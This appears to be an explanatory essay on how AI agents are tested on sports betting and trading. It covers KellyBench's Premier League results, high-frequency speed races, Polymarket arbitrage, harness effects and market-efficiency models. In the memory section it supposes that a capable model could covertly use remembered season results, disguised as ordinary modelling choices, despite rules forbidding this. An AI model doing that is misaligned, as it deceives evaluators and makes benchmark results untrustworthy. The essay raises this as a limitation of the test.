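A month of football or 15 trading days gives an agent little chance to learn from its mistakes. KellyBench, which Grady and colleagues built at General Reasoning, simulates a whole season of betting on the English Premier League. On each of 120 matchdays in 2023–24, the agent sees the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds. It can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or total goals above or below 2.5. Afterwards it receives the results and detailed player statistics. The agent writes its own forecasting programs and can use match results since 1993 and player data since 2008.

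The agent must bet at least once per matchday, though a penny is enough. Its score is the change in the logarithm of its bankroll, the quantity that the Kelly stake maximises. The bookmakers' margin is about 5.3%, so a bettor without an edge loses about 5% of everything staked.

Five models, all current in early 2026, each played the season five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average bets | Log loss compared with the odds |
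|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | +0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost the entire bankroll. Every model's forecasts had a worse log loss than the odds on the bets it placed. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened), so lower is better. Grady and colleagues consider these poor forecasts the main cause of the losses.

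The last column also shows how much bet size mattered. At fair odds, a trader who stakes the full Kelly amount loses this much in log terms per bet, because the difference in log loss is the growth formula with its sign reversed. At 0.016 per bet, GPT-5.4 would have lost about 84% of its bankroll over 115 bets, even without the bookmakers' margin. It lost 8%, probably because it bet much less than the full Kelly amount. In one run it compared its own log loss, 0.974, with the market's, 0.971, concluded that it had no edge, and placed penny bets on 60% of matchdays.

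GPT-5.4's best run shows how much a good result can depend on one bet. The run staked 8% of its bankroll on each bet. After ten straight losses in March and April, an £8.64 bet on a match between Arsenal and Aston Villa returned £86.40. The run started with £220 and finished with about £295. If that bet had lost and the later bets had produced the same wins and losses, it would have finished with about £158.

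GPT-5.4 and Claude both did significantly better than Kimi, but the difference between the two is not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Grady and colleagues acknowledge that these tests may overstate the evidence because every run used the same matches. When they resampled Claude's daily results to build artificial seasons, about a third of those seasons ended in profit.

### Teams the models knew little about

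The season's first match was between newly promoted Burnley and Manchester City, the champions. The odds implied a 12.5% chance of a Burnley win, including the bookmakers' margin. In one run, the program Claude wrote put it at 40.1%.

The program recommended betting a quarter of the Kelly stake, £17 of the £220 bankroll, on Burnley. Claude placed that bet and two smaller ones, and lost £28 in total when City won 3–0. If Burnley's true chance was 12%, betting the full Kelly stake on a forecast of 40.1% would have shrunk the bankroll by about 19% per bet on average in log terms, and betting a quarter of that stake would have shrunk it by about 2%. Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake can rescue a trader who exaggerates a real edge, but it only slows the losses of a trader who has no edge.

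Newly promoted teams caused trouble in nearly every run, and in 22 of the 25 runs the agent had no general method for handling them. Luton, for example, had last played in the top division in 1992, a year before the match records began. Programs that used old results for these clubs, or had none, found huge apparent edges and recommended large bets on the matches for which they had the least relevant data. In one run, Kimi calculated an edge of 233% on Sheffield United, the bottom team, from the club's win rate across all the years in the data. In one GLM-5 run, the agent recognised that its edge on Luton's matches was an artefact and stopped betting on them, but it kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, where it had the same problem.

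### Whether adaptation paid

The Claude run that lost £28 on the first day later made the best recovery in the test. Claude worked out that its program relied too heavily on how often home teams usually win. It built a new one that predicted goals and pulled its forecasts towards the bookmakers' odds. The bankroll fell to £135 and then recovered to £219, almost exactly where it had started.

Across all models, runs that kept updating their programs and strategies lost 11.1% on average, those that adapted partly lost 49.6%, and those that never adapted lost 70.0%. But the stronger models adapted more, so their better results may have had other causes. Comparing runs of the same model avoids this problem. The only Gemini run that retrained its program on new results gained 33.7%, while the other four lost an average of 91%. That is only one run against four, and there are counterexamples among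 other models. Claude's most profitable run changed nothing all season. GPT-5.4's worst run had the most elaborate system for adapting of any of that model's runs. It kept switching to whichever of four betting rules had earned the most so far, and a system like that can spend a whole season reacting to chance results.

### Plans that the agents did not carry out

Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in seven of the 25 runs the agent wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes and never used it when placing bets. In nine runs, the agent had no principled way of setting stakes. GPT-5.4 discussed the theory at length and then bet simple percentages of its bankroll.

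GLM-5 was good at diagnosing its own failures. In its best run, it wrote three critiques of its strategy and correctly identified that it assumed a draw in 25% of matches and overrated home teams, but it corrected neither problem. Kimi struggled to keep track of the task. In one run, it declared 39 times that the season was over while its bankroll fell from £220 to £40.

Some of these failures may reflect difficulty with long tasks more than with betting. Agents in 13 runs had trouble using the betting tools correctly, and Grady and colleagues left out Grok 4.20 and a model from the company Arcee because they could not reliably finish the season. A return on KellyBench therefore partly measures whether a model can stay organised over 500 to 1,000 tool calls. That ability matters to anyone thinking of giving an agent money, but it is different from good judgement about football.

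Software can enforce part of a plan. Wang and colleagues put their agent's limits in software outside the prompt, where the model cannot override them. The software caps each trade, the total at risk and the amount on any one event, closes positions after a set loss, and stops new trades once the account has fallen far enough. They point out that models in Prediction Arena often ignored advice about risk in their prompts but stayed within the built-in limit of 15% per market. Such limits protect the account, but they also make its results less informative about the model, because the results cannot show whether it would have bet too much without them.

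### Grading the strategy instead of the profit

Because one season's profit is so noisy, Grady and colleagues also graded each run's strategy. People with experience at quantitative betting funds helped them write 45 criteria worth 52 points in total. For example, an agent gets one point for using the full Kelly stake, two for using a fraction of it, and one for treating promoted teams specially. Claude scored highest with 26.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 22.3%, GLM-5 with 17.3%, Kimi with 12.7% and Gemini with 8.8%.

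Higher-scoring runs tended to have better returns, though the correlation was only moderate. About 8% of the runs that scored 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, as did about 55% of those that scored 5 or less. The scoring itself creates part of this link, because an agent that earns points for careful staking is less likely to go bankrupt whether or not it understands football. The researchers have published only four of the scoring criteria, to keep future models from learning them, so outsiders cannot check how much of the score depends on staking.

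Grady and colleagues also gave Claude the criteria in advance. Its score rose to 55.0%, and it lost only 0.7% on average over three runs. This is encouraging, but returns in its five ordinary runs ranged from −44.7% to +21.5%, so a ten-point improvement could easily be luck. Giving Claude a research report and more than 30 academic papers on sports betting did not help, though it read only the report and not all the papers thoroughly. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, did not help either.

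Two people provided the human comparison, with a week each to build a forecasting program. One had two years of experience with football models and gained 5.1% from 39 bets. That strategy scored 73.1% on the criteria. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. A standard statistical model published in 1997 lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five AI models. (The paper says at one point that it beat all of them, but its own figures show that GPT-5.4 and Claude did better.)

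Grady and colleagues conclude that the models are "systematically underperforming humans". The strategy scores are better evidence for this than the financial results. Those 39 bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall by the experienced modeller's own probabilities, and the AI researcher finished less than four points ahead of GPT-5.4's average. The experienced modeller's work was visibly more careful, designing about 260 variables and keeping fewer than ten, after rejecting several that had worked for a few seasons and then failed.

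### Memory and other limits of KellyBench

The training data of all five models could have covered the 2023–24 season. Grady and colleagues cut off internet access, told the agents to follow a rules-based strategy, and threatened to wipe out the bankroll of any that did not. During one run, GPT-5.4 wrote from memory that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0, then wrote that it had to rely on its program. The researchers found no sign that any agent used such knowledge.

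A more capable model could use its memory of the season without leaving an obvious trace. The season averaged 3.28 goals per match, compared with a historical average of 2.67, and had fewer draws than normal. A model that remembered this could leave out the usual upward adjustment for draws, which would look like an ordinary modelling choice. Memory is unlikely to explain the losses, but it would make a future profit hard to interpret. Grady and colleagues plan to move to live matches once models start doing well.

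The paper lists other limits too. Premier League odds are among the hardest to beat, and the test uses odds from just before kick-off, when bookmakers may know about a late injury that the agents do not. The test covers only one season and does not include a harness in which several agents share the work. A run with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000, so adding seasons is expensive.

### Tracing a loss to its cause

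A bankroll test can show whether an agent bets less when its forecasts are unreliable, stops when it has no edge, and carries out its own plan. Brier scores and log loss don't measure these behaviors. But the final balance also depends on forecasting and luck, so it cannot show which of these factors caused a poor result.

In one of its bankrupt runs, for example, Kimi wrote a correct function for a quarter of the Kelly stake but had trouble formatting its commands. Its bankroll had grown 16% since the start of the season, to about £256, when a garbled command put £251, or 98% of it, on the match between Burnley and Luton. In the rankings, this run looks the same as one that lost everything through bad forecasts.

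To separate the causes, an evaluator needs a record of each forecast, the stake the agent intended and the stake it placed. Log loss then measures the forecasts alone. Applying the same staking rule to every agent's forecasts shows how much each agent's own choice of stakes raised or lowered its profit. Wang and colleagues did a similar test with five staking rules and one agent. Any difference between the intended and placed stakes is an execution error.

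A profit can hide faults just as easily. In its best run, which gained 21.5%, Claude chose its strategy after a backtest that showed a return of 9,858% because it used the program's own training data. Gemini, in its best run, calculated every stake from a fixed bankroll of £200 instead of the money it had, which kept its winnings from compounding. Someone who saw only the gain of 33.7% would have had no reason to look for this error.

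## What speed, capital, data and software contribute to profit

An agent can make money without forecasting better than anyone else. Trading firms have long earned profits by acting first, paying lower fees or buying data that others lack. An AI system that uses the same equipment and accounts can earn these profits too.

### The race for a stale price

A market maker is a trader who keeps offers to buy and sell posted on an exchange and earns the gap between the two prices. Suppose one offers 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 for $600.02 each. The fund trades in New York, while futures on the same index trade in Chicago. The market maker can lose money in a fraction of a second:

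1. The futures jump in Chicago, which makes each fund share worth $600.10.
2. The market maker's computer sends a message to withdraw the offer at $600.02, which is now stale.
3. Computers at nine other firms notice the same jump and send orders to buy at $600.02.
4. The exchange processes the ten messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message comes first, that buyer gets the shares for 8 cents less than they are worth and makes $80.

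If all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker withdraws the offer in time in only one race out of ten. In the other nine, the firm that reaches the offer first makes $80 from information that everybody had.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found about a thousand such opportunities a day between the S&P 500 future and the largest fund that tracks the index, worth about $75 million a year in total. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the median profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Speed affects only which firm gets the profit, because the amount available depends on the size of the price jump. Firms therefore kept spending to be faster than their rivals. One company spent an estimated $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut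 the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5.

Ordinary market data doesn't show these races, because it leaves out the orders that arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the London Stock Exchange's full message records for nine weeks of 2015, including the failed attempts. The records contained 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The average company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The average race was worth about £2, or roughly £1,000 a day per company. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in shares are worth about $5 billion a year worldwide.

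Six firms won 82% of the London races, but winning sometimes took luck. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. The winner also lost money in about a fifth of races, measured one second later.

No language model can take part in such a race directly. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, the shortest wait before a model starts to answer is 0.19 seconds, for a small model, Tiny Aya Global. That is 27 times as long as the 7-millisecond window of 2011 and at least 19,000 times as long as the usual winning margin in London. The fastest model at completing a whole task, GPT-6 Luna on its low setting, takes about 36 seconds.

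A model can still write a fast trading program in advance, or supervise one. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, suggests letting a fast system handle routine decisions and pass difficult ones to a slower model that reasons in several steps. Any profit from this combination depends on both the program and the firm's connection to the exchange.

### When a worse model earns more

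Speed can also affect a comparison between language models. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces HFTBench, a simulated exchange that replays historical prices second by second. All agents see the same information and start deciding what to do when the gap between the buying and selling prices exceeds a threshold. The exchange gives better prices to agents that answer sooner.

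Kang and colleagues then made models faster by storing some of their internal numbers less precisely, which made their decisions worse. A moderate reduction in response time raised daily profit, but a large one lowered it because the models made too many bad trades. The best balance raised daily profit by up to 26.5%. Two operators could therefore run the same model with different settings and earn different amounts.

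The size of this effect depends on how quickly the simulator's designers chose to make the price worsen with delay. In the London races, a firm that came second usually got nothing.

### Arbitrage bots on Polymarket

Traders also race for arbitrage profits on prediction markets, but more slowly. On Polymarket, a Yes contract and a No contract on the same event together always pay $1. If Yes costs 55 cents and No costs 42, a trader who buys both pays 97 cents and makes 3 cents whatever happens. In an election with several candidates, exactly one candidate's Yes contract will pay, so a trader can also profit by buying all of them for less than $1 in total. A simple program can search for these opportunities continuously.

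Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimated that traders made $39.6 million from arbitrage on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025. Ten accounts made about a fifth of the total. The most profitable account made $2.0 million in 4,049 transactions, an average of about $500 each. The researchers saw "bot-like behaviour" in how many orders the largest accounts placed.

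Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found only $291,424 in profit for the same period. They counted a profit only if the trader bought the contracts within about ten seconds of exchanging them for cash, or assembled a complete set within ten minutes. They also excluded pairs of Yes and No contracts on a single outcome, which made up $10.6 million of the earlier estimate.

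The two studies count arbitrage differently. Suppose a trader buys Yes at 55 cents, the price rises, and half an hour later the trader buys No at 40 cents. The pair cost 95 cents and will pay $1, so the trader has locked in 5 cents. But if the price had fallen instead, the trader would have had a loss. The first study can count this as arbitrage because it grouped purchases made within about an hour, while the second does not. The lower figure is the better estimate of what a bot could earn without making predictions.

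Even the stricter method required some judgment about what to exclude. On 12 December 2025, three accounts made $381,748 in seven minutes from 75 transactions, at prices far from those just before and after. Gebele and colleagues excluded them as possible coordinated transfers. If someone was using the trades to move money between accounts, the winning accounts' profits are not evidence of trading ability.

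A language model may have its best chance of finding arbitrage between contracts that are worded differently but logically connected, such as one on who wins an election and another on the margin of victory. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to find such pairs among markets on the 2024 US presidential election. Traders had made about $95,000 from them, a quarter of one percent of the total arbitrage profit, most of which came from adding up prices. The search covered only one election, so other markets may contain more.

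On Kalshi's election markets, traders with more than 5,000 trades are 0.2% of users and account for 78.7% of the money traded, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*. They are the only group that made a profit, earning 1.5% on the amount they traded. People who traded only once lost 55.9%. Many of the busiest accounts are probably programs, but that doesn't prove that speed made them profitable. The busiest traders may also forecast better, and traders who keep losing are likely to stop long before their 5,000th trade.

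### Fees, spreads and money that has to wait

How a trader places an order can matter as much as the forecast behind it. Suppose a contract has a 62% chance of paying out $1, the best offer to sell is 61 cents and the best offer to buy is 59 cents, a difference called the spread. A trader in a hurry buys at 61 cents and, under the Kalshi fees in Arora and Malpani's replays, pays another 1.7 cents, for an expected loss of 0.7 cents. A patient trader offers to buy at 59 cents. If someone accepts, the fee is 0.4 cents and the expected profit is 2.6 cents. However, better-informed traders are the most likely to accept, a problem called adverse selection.

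Arora and Malpani also tested a trading rule without a language model. It buys a contract when the price falls well below its recent average and sells when the price rises well above it, mostly by posting offers and waiting. The rule gained 1.7%, while the LLM agent lost 2.8%. But $64.10 of the rule's $66.68 profit came from a single bitcoin event, so there is little reason to expect it to remain profitable.

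Some exchanges pay traders a rebate for posting offers, which can make a trader who breaks even on prices profitable. Polymarket has such a programme, and *The Ghosts of Polymarket* (2026) describes traders who collected the rewards and cancelled their offers as soon as anyone accepted them. In the *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), the top 1% of accounts that post offers are responsible for 84.1% of the volume traded against posted offers.

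Slippage is the difference between the price a trader expected and the price the trader got. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) found median slippage of one cent per contract in automated trades that copied purchases by other Polymarket accounts. If the original trader pays 50 cents for a contract worth 52, a follower who pays 51 gets only half the expected profit.

Capital matters too, because some profits take months to arrive. A set of contracts that costs 98 cents and is certain to pay $1 in six months earns about 4% a year, no more than cash held at 4% interest. Someone with no other use for the money might buy it, but a trader who could use the same dollars every day would not. This helps explain why price gaps on Polymarket can last. More than half of the gaps that Gebele and colleagues timed in spring 2026 stayed open for at least 50 minutes. The rest lasted a median of about 16 seconds.

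The exchange's software affects which price gaps are profitable. In an election with three candidates, No contracts on all three will pay $2 in total, since two candidates must lose. Polymarket lets anyone who holds all three exchange them for the $2 immediately, but it offers no such exchange for a complete set of Yes contracts. Gebele and colleagues found that nearly all the remaining price gaps were on the Yes side. Over the period they studied, traders made $1.09 million by exchanging contracts early and only $32,000 by collecting complete sets to hold until the result.

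### Market impact and capacity

A large order uses up the best offers and then has to accept worse ones. Traders often estimate the effect with the square-root rule:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Traders usually split a large order into pieces and buy the first ones before the price has moved much. Their average extra cost is therefore lower, at roughly two-thirds of the full impact. Suppose an agent correctly expects a share to rise by 0.5%. The share's daily volatility is 2%, and investors trade $50 million of it a day. Ignoring fees and the spread, the expected profit depends on the order:

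| Order | Price impact | Average extra cost | Return on the trade | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.03% | 0.02% | +0.48% | $48 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.28% | 0.19% | +0.31% | $3,114 |
| $3,125,000 | 0.50% | 0.33% | +0.17% | $5,208 |
| $10,000,000 | 0.89% | 0.60% | −0.10% | −$9,628 |

The most profitable order is about $3.1 million, and above about $7 million the trade loses money. That limit is the trade's capacity. The $10,000 account gets nearly three times the percentage return of the $3.1 million order, with exactly the same forecast. A contest that ranks small accounts by return can therefore make a strategy look better than it would be for a fund, and a fund's modest return can conceal a good forecast. (The rule fits large orders better than small ones, which mainly pay the spread.)

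Some opportunities are too small to interest a fund. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) covers 173 basketball games in February and March 2026. One contract pays $1 if the favourite wins, and another pays $1 if the underdog wins or loses by a single point. At least one must pay, so a trader who buys both for less than $1 in total is certain to profit.

This happened 290 times, usually near the end of a game, for a median of 16 seconds and a median return of about 1%. But in 77% of cases, a trader could buy only about 15 pairs of contracts on average, for a profit of about 15 cents. At that size, catching all 290 would have made about $43 in a month. Cheng and colleagues checked prices only every few seconds, so they may have missed many shorter gaps.

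A $10,000 account can make trades too small to be worth a fund's time, and its orders barely move the price. But it can't negotiate lower fees or spread the cost of fast connections over billions of dollars of trades, and it often pays more to borrow. The net effect of account size is hard to predict. A model that does well with $10,000 might do worse with $10 million because its larger orders move the price, or better because it pays lower fees.

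### Data and inside information

The simplest data advantage is seeing the same prices sooner. Exchanges sell direct feeds of their own prices, which arrive before the combined feed that many other investors use. Firms also pay to keep their computers in the exchange's building. Aquilina and colleagues list both among the costs of competing on speed.

Other data is valuable because few people have it. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents, and a firm pays $50,000 for a private poll that correctly puts the chance at 65%. The expected profit is 5 cents per contract, so the firm has to buy a million contracts, for $600,000, to recover the cost of the poll. It would have to buy even more if its own orders raised the price. A trader with $10,000 could buy only about 16,667 contracts, for an expected profit of $833 before paying for the poll. A trader with more capital can therefore afford research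 that a smaller trader can't, even if both use the same model to interpret it.

Better data doesn't guarantee profit. In Elm Wealth's original experiment, financially trained people who saw the next day's front page only broke even on average. When data does help, the account balance doesn't show whether the trader worked something out or already knew it.

*The Ghosts of Polymarket* documents an extreme case. Polymarket matches orders on its own servers and settles them on a blockchain slightly later. Some traders placed an order just before a contract expired, waited for the outcome, and made the settlement fail if they had lost.

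One account did this in contracts on whether a cryptocurrency would rise or fall over five minutes. It traded in 360 of these markets, where the researchers recorded 120 cancellation attacks. It won 286 of the 287 positions it allowed to settle. The account wasn't forecasting, since all its matches were timestamped after the outcome was known, but its record would still be overwhelmingly significant in tests for luck.

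Inside information in the usual sense creates the same problem as this abuse of the exchange's software. Suppose an employee knows that a company will launch a product tomorrow and buys Yes contracts at 30 cents. An outsider correctly infers the launch from job advertisements and shipping records and buys at the same price on the same day. Both make 70 cents per contract. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to find out what each knew and when they learned it.

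An AI agent with web search may trade on a published result that other traders haven't yet noticed, or on a leaked document that it doesn't recognise as leaked. Finding such information first is a useful ability, but a different one from forecasting. A record of the agent's searches would show what it had read before each trade.

Contest organisers can give every model the same data, as Nof1 did with the price lists in Alpha Arena. Differences in data then cannot explain the ranking, but the choice of data can still affect the size of the profits. A model that lost money with only price lists might have made money with good news coverage, and a model that reads news well could not use that ability.

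### Agent Market Arena

The last source of profit is the harness. *When Agents Trade* tests its effect in Agent Market Arena, which runs the same models in four different harnesses:

- InvestorAgent is a single agent with a memory of its past decisions.
- TradeAgent has several agents play analysts who debate each trade, followed by a trader and a risk manager.
- HedgeFundAgent combines the opinions of 16 agents, some of which imitate famous investors, through two managers.
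- DeepFundAgent uses news, price patterns and a record of its earlier positions.

Each harness ran with two Claude models (Sonnet 4 and the smaller 3.5 Haiku), two from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o) and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. From 1 August to 30 September 2025, the agents used simulated money to trade bitcoin, ether and shares in Tesla and the drug company BioMarin. Once a day, each agent received prices and a news summary and decided whether to bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out. The table shows the lowest and highest return among the five models, in percent.

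| Harness | Tesla | BioMarin | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestorAgent | +10.6 to +40.8 | −13.9 to +3.8 | −7.1 to −1.2 | −6.4 to +5.6 |
| TradeAgent | −38.7 to +21.9 | −9.5 to +14.6 | −14.5 to +5.0 | −12.9 to +9.8 |
| DeepFundAgent | −15.4 to +13.9 | −1.1 to +5.5 | −8.2 to +1.7 | −13.1 to +18.0 |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2 | +23.7 | −9.1 | +39.7 |
| Buy and hold | +46.9 | −6.9 | +0.7 | +18.6 |

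*When Agents Trade* concludes that the harness affected results much more than the model did, and that better harnesses may therefore be worth more than better models. The first claim is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

The main problem is that HedgeFundAgent had exactly the same return with all five models on each of the four assets. The paper attributes this to the harness's many agents smoothing out differences between models. But to produce identical results, the five models would have to make equivalent decisions every day for two months. It seems more likely that fixed rules in the harness determined the trades, or that an error copied one model's results to the others. Either way, because HedgeFundAgent's returns are extreme and identical across models, they make the choice of harness look important and the choice of model look irrelevant.

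Without it, the results are mixed. On Tesla, the average returns of the best and worst harnesses differ by 32 percentage points, and those of the best and worst models by 18. The harness also made more difference on ether (12 points against 7), but the model made more difference on bitcoin (10 against 5) and slightly more on BioMarin (11 against 9). Chance tends to widen the gaps between models somewhat more than those between harnesses, because each model's average comes from three results and each harness's from five. Still, the choice of model can have a large effect. Switching from GPT-4.1 to Gemini inside TradeAgent changed the return on Tesla by 61 points.

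The paper's claim that agents "consistently outperform" buying and holding is wrong by its own figures. The agents had a higher return in only 23 of the 80 combinations, and ten of those were HedgeFundAgent's repeated results. No agent had a higher return than buying and holding Tesla. InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1 had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio on Tesla, 6.5 compared with 6.0, but the typical error in a Sharpe ratio over two months is about 2.4.

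The returns in the table also leave out trading costs, although the project's website shows returns with fees too. If each trade costs 0.1% of the amount traded, an agent that switches every day between betting on a rise and betting on a fall would pay about 8% of its capital over the test's 42 stock-market days, because each switch trades twice its capital. Including costs could therefore change the ranking of harnesses that trade at different rates.

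Other experiments show the effects of individual parts of the harness more clearly. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) changed how an agent searches its memory for similar situations, comparing numerical market indicators directly instead of written descriptions. Across five assets, the agent predicted the direction of prices correctly 2 to 11 percentage points more often, and each search took 0.006 seconds instead of 3.1. The improvement came from the software, though better predictions would not necessarily have made money.

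### Confound or capability

When profit depends on the harness, the harness is a confound for anyone who wants to know which model is better, because it affects the result but isn't what they are trying to measure. If Claude in a good harness beats GPT in a bad one, the difference may be due more to the engineers who built the harnesses than to the models. Even a shared harness may favour one model, as TradeAgent apparently favoured Gemini.

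The opposing view is that a model needs a harness to get anything done, and that building a good one is an ability worth testing. People don't take away professional traders' spreadsheets to judge their skill. Models now write much of their own software, and in KellyBench they had to write their own forecasting programs. Giving Claude its maker's harness in that test didn't improve its results. If a model notices that its order-handling code incurs unnecessary fees and fixes it, the money saved is evidence of useful ability, even if its forecasts are no better.

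The second view is stronger when the model built the harness itself. If a firm's engineers spent a year building it, a good result shows that the model can work inside a well-designed system, and the engineers deserve much of the credit. More of the credit belongs to the model if it wrote the harness from a short description of the task, though it may have borrowed from published trading code. Who wrote which part matters less to an investor deciding whether to invest in the whole operation, unless the firm plans to replace the model.

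## How competition shrinks trading profits

A trading firm whose speed stays the same will start losing races for stale prices once its rivals get faster. Similarly, a forecaster's profit falls if other traders improve and the forecaster doesn't, because the price reflects what those traders know.

### The same forecast in many hands

Suppose several traders all work out, correctly, that a share is worth 12 cents more than its price. Every million shares they buy between them raises the price by 1 cent, and for simplicity they all pay the final price. A trader who is alone does best by buying 6 million shares. The price rises by 6 cents, which leaves 6 cents of profit on each share, or $360,000. With n traders, each buying the amount that pays best given what the others buy:

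shares bought by each = 12 ÷ (n + 1) million

profit of each = $10,000 × [12 ÷ (n + 1)]²

| Traders | Shares bought by each | Rise in price | Profit of each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 million | 6.0 cents | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| 2 | 4 million | 8.0 cents | $160,000 | $320,000 |
| 10 | 1.1 million | 10.9 cents | $11,900 | $119,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 million | 11.9 cents | $141 | $14,100 |

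All the traders are equally right, and they could all be copies of one AI model. Someone who ran ten copies, each trading for itself, would make in total a third of what a single copy would make alone. The accounts in a contest like Alpha Arena are too small for their own orders to move prices much, but firms with far more money may be running the same models on the same news.

Profits can also disappear as rivals improve from year to year. Suppose certain events have a true chance of 65%, and a model forecasts 63%. While the contracts cost 60 cents, the model buys them and makes an average of 5 cents on each. Once other traders have pushed the price to 63 cents, the same model has no reason to buy. Its maker may then release a better version that forecasts 64%, but if rival models also forecast 64%, the price will be about 64 cents and the new version will earn nothing either, even though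 its Brier score would show the improvement.

### Why some profit has to remain

Competition cannot remove all trading profit if information costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already reflected all information, nobody could earn back the cost of research. Traders would stop doing research, prices would become less accurate, and research would become profitable again. The market therefore settles at "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices are just inaccurate enough for traders to recover the cost of their research.

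In the example with the 12-cent gap, suppose research costs each trader $10,000. Eleven traders would each buy a million shares and make $10,000, just enough to cover their research. If a twelfth joined, all of them would lose money. The price therefore rises by 11 of the 12 cents, and the last cent remains because another trader could not earn back the cost of the research. If research cost only $2,500, 23 traders could break even, and the remaining gap would shrink to half a cent.

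Grossman and Stiglitz worked this out for a market with one risky asset. Its payoff has a part that any trader can learn by paying a cost c and a part that nobody can know. Traders who don't pay watch the price for clues. They can't read it perfectly, because the price also moves for unrelated reasons, such as changes in the number of shares for sale. As more traders pay, the advantage of paying shrinks, partly because the price gives away more of what they know and partly because each has fewer uninformed people to trade with. Traders keep switching until both groups are equally well off, which happens when:

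variance of the payoff given only the price ÷ variance given the information = e^(2 × a × c)

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and c is the cost of information. If a × c is 0.05, traders who see only the price face about 10.5% more variance than those who paid for the information. If the cost halves, they face about 5.1% more. The amount of random trading doesn't appear in the formula because more random trading attracts more informed traders, until the price is as informative as before. Grossman and Stiglitz proved their results only for markets with particular preferences and bell-curve payoffs, and called the general versions conjectures.

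A language model that reads company news for a few cents lowers c, the cost of information, for everyone, so it should make prices more accurate and reduce what any one reader can earn. In the formal model, all traders are alike, and those who pay for information do no better, after that cost, than those who don't. Real firms differ in how cheaply and how well they do research. If a piece of research earns $10,000 and costs a rival $10,000 to do, the rival breaks even, while a firm that can do it for $4,000 keeps $6,000. A lasting profit therefore partly measures how much cheaper or better a trader's research is than that of the rival who barely breaks even.

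### When money follows skill

An investment fund also faces competition among its own investors. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) presents a model in which investors keep adding money to any fund they expect to beat its benchmark portfolio after fees. A larger fund has higher trading costs, so the new money gradually removes the advantage that attracted it.

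Suppose a manager can beat the benchmark portfolio by 6% a year on the first dollar. Trading costs take 1 percentage point of return for every $100 million actively traded, and the fee is 1.5%. At $100 million, investors get 6 − 1 − 1.5 = 3.5% more than the benchmark portfolio, so they add more money. At $300 million, they still get 1.5% more. Actively trading more than that would reduce the fund's total gain, so the manager puts any further money into an index fund and charges the same fee on it. Investors stop adding money when the fund reaches $600 million. At that size, the actively traded half gains $9 million a year over the benchmark portfolio, but all of it goes to fees, so investors get exactly the benchmark return.

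The general formula is:

size of fund = skill² ÷ (4 × rise in costs per dollar traded × fee)

| Extra return on the first dollar | Actively traded | Size of fund | Extra return before fees | Extra return after fees | Fees per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $150 million | $150 million | 1.5% | 0% | $2.25 million |
| 6% | $300 million | $600 million | 1.5% | 0% | $9 million |
| 9% | $450 million | $1,350 million | 1.5% | 0% | $20.25 million |

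The best manager is three times as skilled as the worst and earns nine times as much, yet their percentage returns are identical.

Investors don't know a manager's skill and have to infer it from returns. With the values Berk and Green chose, a new fund that beats its benchmark portfolio by 10 percentage points in its first year grows by about 63%. A 20-year-old fund with the same result grows by about 23%, because investors already know more about it. In both cases, the expected extra return for the next year is zero. A fund's past wins therefore shouldn't predict future ones, whether its manager is skilled or lucky, so the weak persistence in fund rankings is poor evidence against skill.

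Berk and Green had to assume a great deal of skill to match how often real funds survive and how fast they attract money. In their model, the average manager beats the benchmark portfolio by 6.5% on the first dollar, and about 80% of managers can earn more than their fees. Fama and French's estimates imply that only about one manager in 44 had a true alpha above 2.5% before fees. Both results can be right, since Fama and French measured funds that had already grown. But the 80% figure depends on investors being rational. If investors just chased past returns, money would flow to winners even if no manager had any skill. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, also argues that the model mishandles what happens when gains or losses move a fund away from its best size.

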